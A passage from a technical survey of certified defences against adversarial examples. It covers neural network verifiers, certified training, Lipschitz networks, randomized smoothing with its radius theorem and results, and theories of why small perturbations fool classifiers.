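- If only the second is active, it is at most 0.2 by itself.

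| Method | Lower bound on y, original network | Lower bound on y, modified network |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| linear bounds | 0.1 | 0 |
| linear bounds and branching | 0.1, no split needed | 0.1 after two splits |
| true minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the worst case, branch and bound has to search all 2ⁿ sign patterns, so it does not escape NP-completeness. It is useful because a good bound can settle a part that contains a huge number of patterns. The most successful verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. The β refers to extra variables that include the condition of each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the bound calculation. Ladner and colleagues say that it also uses cutting planes, which are further inequalities that tighten the bounds, and an exact solver for small networks.

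### Training a network to be easy to certify

Verification is much easier if the network was trained with it in mind. In certified training, the trainer computes a lower bound mᵢ on the correct class's score minus the score of each wrong class i, and minimises the loss at those bounds:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

The loss computed from the bounds is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because its search may miss the worst perturbation. For the original small network, the loss is 0.55 at the unperturbed input and 0.64 under the true worst perturbation, but the interval bound of −0.1 gives 0.74. Training has to reduce this last figure, and one way is to tighten the bounds.

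Suppose training halves the first-layer weights. The hidden units then lie in [0, 0.1] and the interval bound rises to 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the method that takes the least computation can certify the input without any splits. But the output is now 0.3 − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|. Suppose an input with |x₁ − x₂| = 0.5 belongs to the other class. The original network outputs −0.2 and classifies it correctly, while the new one outputs 0.05 and misclassifies it. Large networks lose clean accuracy for much the same reason, since training for tight interval bounds penalises weights needed to tell classes apart.

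Newer methods reduce this drawback by mixing the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples, so that the bounds only have to be tight enough for a stronger verifier to complete the proof. Konstantin Kaulen used one of these methods, MTL-IBP from De Palma and colleagues, to train six networks for the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six have seven layers, like the network that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses to match recent work. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since any undecided image might be robust.

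| Data and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
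| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one's, but the wide one could be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on about one image in seven. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a faster verifier or a longer time limit can change the ranking. But waiting longer takes a lot of computing, and the 2,994 timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time in total.

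Many papers use an incomplete verifier because it takes less computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, certifies one set of retrained CIFAR-10 networks with CROWN and reports their accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change anywhere, which makes a separate calculation over each perturbation set unnecessary. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between any two of a classifier's scores. A wrong class can then overtake the predicted one only if the change is large enough to close the gap between them, so the answer is constant within any distance smaller than

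r = (highest score − second-highest score) / L

If the top class scores 3 points above the runner-up, and that gap can change by at most L = 2 per unit of input perturbation, the certified radius is 1.5. The verifier only has to run the network once and divide the gap by L.

A small L is hard to find. Khan and colleagues note that computing the best possible constant is NP-hard even for two layers. The usual substitute is the product of the separate layers' constants, which is sound but can be very loose. In the original small network, an l-infinity change of size d moves y by at most 2d, so at the input (0.5, 0.5), where y = 0.3, the formula gives a radius of 0.15, which is exact. Multiplying layer by layer gives a constant of 2 × 2 = 4 and a radius of only 0.075, too small for the budget of 0.1. The multiplication loses the same information whose loss made the interval bound fail.

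In a network with ten layers that each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024. Designers therefore build networks that limit each layer's constant, for instance by using weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it, which gives each layer an l2 constant of 1. A low constant is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same scores has a constant of zero. Training has to create large gaps between the scores while keeping L small, and this restricts what the network can learn.

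How a constraint on the Lipschitz constant is enforced determines whether it yields certificates. Khan and colleagues penalise their network during training whenever randomly chosen noise changes its internal representation too much. This encourages a low constant but doesn't guarantee one between the sampled points, so it yields no certificates.

The margin formula also provides global robustness with abstention, as Cullen and colleagues define it. If a model answers only when the gap between its two highest scores exceeds L·ε, no two inputs within ε of each other can get different answers, although one may get no answer. Cullen and colleagues say that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as randomized smoothing, the main probabilistic method, but work with fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

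### What verifiers can settle in practice

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. Many concern robustness of image classifiers, but others concern aircraft advice, power grids or database software. These are some of the groups:

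| Group | Weights in the network | Input values | Problems | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
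| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems, or 93.8%. A tool called Vibecheck solved 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

These shares are a poor guide to networks in general. Almost a third of the problems come from the tiny sentence classifiers, and the VGG-16 group includes problems in which only one pixel may change. Other groups exclude some easier problems. The CIFAR-100 group leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify, and the vision transformer group leaves out both those images and any for which a strong PGD attack finds an error. α,β-CROWN also won the year before, solving 2,575 problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition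 (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That competition had only 16 groups in its main track, so the rise since then does not measure progress.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives a better idea of what the advanced methods add. It runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching.

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
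| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which probably explains part of the gap. The pattern still fits the theory, because finding one counterexample is often easy, while a proof has to cover every allowed input.

Soundness also depends on the software. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637 problems, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Some tools don't aim for soundness. For example, SobolBox reports that a property holds when sampling and local search find no violation, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Rounding can also cause disagreements, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers hope eventually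 to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under attack at l-infinity 8/255. Kaulen's best network at the same norm and budget has 35.49% certified accuracy and 57.19% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about 40 points below the RobustBench network's accuracy under attack, and even on unaltered images it is less accurate than the RobustBench network is under attack.

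Most of this gap comes from training a network that can be certified at all, not from loose bounds. Timeouts left only 1.34% of the images undecided, so even a perfect verifier could certify a robust accuracy of at most 36.83% for this network. Certifying the leaderboard network instead is not currently realistic. It has the same architecture as a network with 366 million weights, roughly a hundred times as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network in the competition, and it was not trained to have tight bounds.

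Kaulen's 35.49% at 8/255 is below the record for deterministic methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that budget and therefore omits it from its own comparison of ReLU networks. ReLU networks with certified training do better at small budgets, and the 66.04% at 2/255 is among the strongest such results.

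Few certified results can be compared directly with RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, which ranks models at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Certified training of ReLU networks has mostly been limited to TinyImageNet or to ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the leaderboard's. The best certified accuracy in Kaulen's TinyImageNet tests is 28.35%. Lipschitz-bounded networks such as LipNeXt can handle ImageNet, but their certificates usually cover l2 balls, and on a full-size image even an l2 ball of radius 1 is far too small to cover the leaderboard's l-infinity budget.

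## Randomized smoothing: certificates by majority vote under noise

The verifiers described so far follow a calculation through every layer of a network, so they work poorly on large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A theorem then converts that answer's share of the votes into a distance the input can move within which the result cannot change.

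The network that labels the noisy copies is called the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is the noise, drawn independently for each input value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers usually set σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 28, far more than the 0.5 usually allowed to an attacker.

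### The radius theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result that most later work uses. Suppose the base classifier gives class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and gives no other class to more than a share p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with an l2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

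Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. All the other classes together can have at most 1 − p_A of the votes. Using that as p_B simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 it gives:

| Lower bound on the top class's share | Φ⁻¹ of that share | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
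| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.90 |

The proof bounds how much a change δ could reduce the vote for A, given only that f returns A on at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x. The worst such f makes its errors where they remove the most votes for A after the move to x + δ. These are the points whose probability increases by the largest factor, which for Gaussian noise are the points furthest in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore a half-space, returning A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other.

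Only the noise along the direction of δ now matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve. If A has exactly p_A of the votes at x, the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the input toward it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Suppose a base classifier assigns class A to a share p_A of the copies of an input made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When the input is shifted by δ, this share falls the most if the classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ. Even then, class A keeps more than half the vote as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound is therefore the certified radius for every base classifier with the same vote share.

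The proof holds for networks of any size or design. The radius is the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof that links smoothing to Lipschitz bounds. Adding noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, even if the base classifier's scores jump abruptly.

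### An earlier route through differential privacy

Cohen and colleagues did not invent the method. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, presented the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet, under the name PixelDP. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing any one person's record. It requires enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any set S of outputs:

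P(output in S) ≤ eᵃ · P(output in S after the change) + b

Small values of a and b mean strong privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their network adds noise to the image or to an early layer, then averages the resulting class scores over many runs. If the privacy condition holds for all changes up to a given size, no such change can alter the answer when

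average top score > e²ᵃ · (average score of the runner-up) + (1 + eᵃ) · b

With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a top score of 0.8, the runner-up's score must be below about 0.28. This argument is sound, but it is loose because it bounds the two scores separately and allows for changes that Gaussian noise rules out. At an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, PixelDP had a certified accuracy of 16%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues, though the two also used different networks.

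### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure for one input is:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p_A for the class's true share, at 99.9% confidence.
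4. If p_A is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new noisy copies because a class chosen for getting the most votes in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

If the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "panda", the lower limit is about 0.990, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. If it labels 99 out of only 100 copies "panda", the observed share is nearly the same, but the lower limit drops to 0.91 and the radius to about 0.67.

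Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share of votes for a class were p, the chance that all n copies vote for it would be pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, we can rule out only values of p for which this chance is below 0.001, so the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, that limit is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the base classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained had 67% accuracy on unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

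Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A also weakens the certificate. If A has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure certifies only 0.13. If A has 45% and the runner-up 10%, the procedure abstains even though A is far ahead.

The certificate applies only to the vote. A tiny perturbation may still fool the base classifier when it is run on the altered image without noise, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote. Strictly, the guarantee is about the vote over all possible noise, which a deployed system can only approximate with a finite sample. Like other certificates, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

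The stated radius also has up to a 0.1% chance per input of being too large, which means at most ten false certificates on average in a test set of 10,000 images. Hu and colleagues, who work on a rival deterministic method, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees have to be absolute. They also argue that a lower error rate takes many more noisy copies, but when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

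The long computing time is harder to avoid. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours at that rate. Prediction without a certificate, using 100 copies per image, took only 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time at σ = 0.25.

The faster procedure also abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the certified radius, where the top two classes may be nearly tied. The system then often abstains, even though the top class hasn't changed.

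### Training the base classifier for the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies very noisy images correctly. Ordinary training doesn't teach this, so Cohen and colleagues added the same Gaussian noise to their training images.

Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training. At each step, they search for a small perturbation that hurts the smoothed classifier, then train the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The search has to average the correct class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm, because the smoothed classifier depends on that average. If the probability is 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the loss of the average probability is 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 1.20, most of which comes from the second copy. Cohen and colleagues had tried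 an attack based on the average of the losses and found it ineffective.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training but kept the networks and certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues, so the comparison isolates the effect of training fairly well. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger, from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Pre-training and unlabelled images raised the CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.5 further, from 58% to 63%. The sampled vote supplies the certificate, so adversarial training, which offers no proof by itself, only has to produce a good base classifier.

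### Denoising before classifying

Another method, denoised smoothing, removes the noise by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier f. The theorem still applies because it doesn't depend on how f works.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are mostly used to generate images, but they are trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, which is the task that smoothing creates. The method rescales each noisy copy, selects the noise strength that matches σ, denoises once and classifies the result. A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps. Using one step saves most of the computation and also gave better accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that further steps can only destroy information about the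 original image.

The ImageNet test used a publicly available denoiser with 552 million weights and a publicly available classifier with 305 million, with no additional training. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best, and accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%. But at radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, below the 20% that Salman and colleagues achieved.

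Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced some of the remaining errors to the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. When the denoiser misestimates the noise, it leaves some of it in the image. To reduce these errors, they use a method similar to adversarial training, in which they search for noise that makes the denoised images as hard as possible to classify and fine-tune the classifier on those images.

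| ImageNet certified accuracy | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1.5 | l2 radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| same method, smaller fine-tuned classifier, tested by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68% | 49% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 56% | 29% |

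Each entry is the best result over several noise levels, so no single model achieves a whole row. Hedayatnia and colleagues also report 64% at radius 1 and 40% at radius 2. They call their results the state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Their lead over the 71.1%, which comes from 1,000 images, could easily be due to chance. The gains at radius 1.5 and 3 are too large to be explained by chance.

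In this test, which used σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, an input could be certified at radius 3 only if at most three copies disagreed.

Other recent work aims to improve both accuracy and speed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising process and improves on Carlini and colleagues by two points on unaltered ImageNet images, but the gap narrows as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy and almost ten times the speed. On CIFAR-10 it claims 81.0% at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large gain calls for caution, because a certificate for the approximation applies to the real vote only if the error between them is bounded.

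### The dimension barrier for l-infinity

Gaussian smoothing certifies l2 balls, so its guarantees shrink when converted to l-infinity. An l2 radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5.3/255 to each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.76/255 in a full-size ImageNet image.

Covering the usual ImageNet l∞ budget of 4/255 requires an l2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above. Even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 2.6, more than two and a half times the range from black to white.

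Changing the shape of the noise helped for l1. In the comparison just mentioned, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 1 was 59.4% with uniform noise and 38.8% with Laplace noise. For l-infinity, changing the noise doesn't solve the problem, and a short argument shows why.

Suppose we add independent noise to each of the d values in an image, drawn from any distribution with standard deviation σ. The image's average brightness then has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, because much of the noise cancels. Suppose also that the base classifier labels an image "panda" unless its average brightness exceeds that of the original photograph by more than 2.33σ/√d. When d is large, about 99% of the noisy copies are labeled "panda". If an attacker raises every value by slightly more than 2.33σ/√d, over half of the noisy copies get a different label, and the majority vote changes.

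A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold for this base classifier too, since a better one could produce the same shares. Its l-infinity radius at a 99% share therefore cannot exceed about 2.33σ/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves. In 2020, Yang et al. and Kumar et al. proved more general limits that also shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

The barrier assumes that σ stays fixed as images grow. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures of the same scene remain recognisable under more noise. Enlarging an image from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 replaces each pixel with sixteen. Averaging each block of sixteen cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large, which in principle offsets all of the loss from the extra pixels. But the ImageNet experiments above used no more noise than the CIFAR-10 ones.

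On CIFAR-10, smoothing can still compete with deterministic verifiers at small l-infinity budgets. A fine-tuned version of the method by Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers an l-infinity budget of 2.3/255. The best of Kaulen's deterministically verified networks reached 66.04% at 2/255. Smoothing falls behind at 8/255, which requires an l2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at a radius of 1.75, while Kaulen's network reached 35.49% at 8/255.

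### An l2 certificate for an l-infinity threat

Converting an l2 certificate to l-infinity loses much less when the input has fewer values. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) smoothed two language models, each with 8 billion weights, trained to classify network traffic records as normal or as a type of attack. The attacker may change each feature they control, such as packet size or port number, by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. This is an l-infinity threat, but the certificate is in l2.

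Li adds noise only to the features an attacker can set directly. There are 14, 25 or 27 of these, depending on the dataset. To cover the l-infinity budget of 0.05, the l2 radius must be 0.05 times the square root of that number.

| Dataset and model | Radius needed | Certified accuracy at l2 0.05 | Certified accuracy at the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% |
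| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 0.187 | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 0.250 | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 0.260 | 69.0% | 64.9% |

The "0.05" in the first accuracy column is an l2 radius, which covers l-infinity changes only up to between 0.010 and 0.013, so it does not match the "0.05" in the threat column. Li warns about this mismatch and treats the last column as the relevant one for security. Accuracy there is up to 17 points lower, but most of the protection remains because converting between the two norms involves a factor of the square root of the input dimension. That factor is only about 5 for 27 dimensions, compared with 388 for an ImageNet image.

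The test sets contain 120 to 168 traffic records, so most of these percentages are uncertain by seven points or more. Certified accuracy also depended heavily on noise in the training data. On the first two datasets, models trained without noisy records had certified accuracies between 14% and 57% at radius 0.05. The RT-IoT2022 models had certified accuracies of only 4% and 10% until Li doubled the number of noisy copies in their training data.

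Because each run of a language model is slow, Li used only 200 noisy copies per record. With that many copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 0.46. Some of the features the attacker controls are on/off flags in the packet header, coded as 0 and 1. Flipping one is a change of size 1, which is larger than the stated threat allows and larger than any certified radius in the table.

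## Why small perturbations work and whether they can be eliminated

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes fool neural networks. The answer affects how far defences can improve. Better training could fix a flaw in training, but a property of the data or of high-dimensional space might limit every model. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument holds for linear models and is a rough guide for deep ones. Later explanations start from patterns in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or the range of images a network assigns to a class.

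### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fooled because they have learned something true about the data. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so under attack:

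useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the class of an ordinary input but not of one an attacker has perturbed. Suppose an input consists of two values. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely mostly on the second value. But an attacker who can shift each value by 0.2 can move the second from one class's average to the other's, so that its sign is right only 2% of the time. A shift of the same size leaves the first value's sign right 79% of the time.

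To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

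| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result, since guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network could score this well only because the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

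In a companion experiment, the researchers took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. This kept the features the robust network used and made the others uninformative. A network trained on the new images in the ordinary way was substantially robust. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

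Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the feature explanation

The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In one, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also slightly change robust features, which could explain some of the accuracy. He found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy when the target classes were random. The objection is weaker for the 43.7% result, because under the fixed rule the robust features still point to the wrong class.

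In his reply, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A network trained on them did not learn to classify real images, so the explanation does not cover every adversarial example, and some exploit peculiarities of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues agree but reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable even if other causes exist.

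Untrained networks can also be vulnerable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small perturbations can change the output of various image networks with random weights. Features of the data cannot cause this vulnerability, so the design of the networks must contribute to it.

The experiments show that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them alone. They do not measure what share of ordinary adversarial examples depends on these features, or settle why people miss them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse, or that people cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image.

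### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

A second explanation does not depend on the properties of photographs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied the artificial task of classifying points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

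A gradient search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The search stayed on the inner sphere, so the correct class could not change. That distance is small for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A model that makes few errors can still have one close to most points, because in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere lies close to any equator. If x is a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each of its coordinates is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Suppose a model gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and its errors form a cap around one pole. The cap contains every point whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33/√n, which is 0.104 for n = 500. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.1 from an error.

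A cap is also the best case. A classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, implies that among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the furthest from the rest of the sphere on average. For a model with accuracy p of at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

This limit holds for every model, however it was trained. Doubling the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues measured came close to the limit, so their vulnerability was about as small as it could be at their error rates.

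The argument requires that the data fill the sphere evenly and that the model make some errors. A model that makes no errors has no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network whose design suited the task. Trained on the same 50 million points, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on one million points, it still had adversarial examples, even though it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

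*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies similar reasoning to noisy images, where the tester adds the noise and therefore knows its distribution. If a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 5.5. The paper uses the same half-space calculation as randomized smoothing, but to show that errors are near instead of far. The bound applies directly only to the noisy copies, which may behave differently from the clean image.

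### What the inevitability theorems assume

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Their theorem needs three premises:

- Each class has a probability density over the cube that nowhere exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube would have U = 1.
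- The classifier gives every point in the cube a class, including points that look like pure noise.
- The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question. At most one class can fail this.

A random image from such a class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and the probability is at least 87% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, but that number affects how large U can be.

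Suppose instead that, in one class of CIFAR-10 images, each of the 3,072 values stays within half of its possible range. The class then fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is 36 times the usual limit. Photographs are probably far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. For l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the simple formula guarantees nothing even if the class fills the whole cube.

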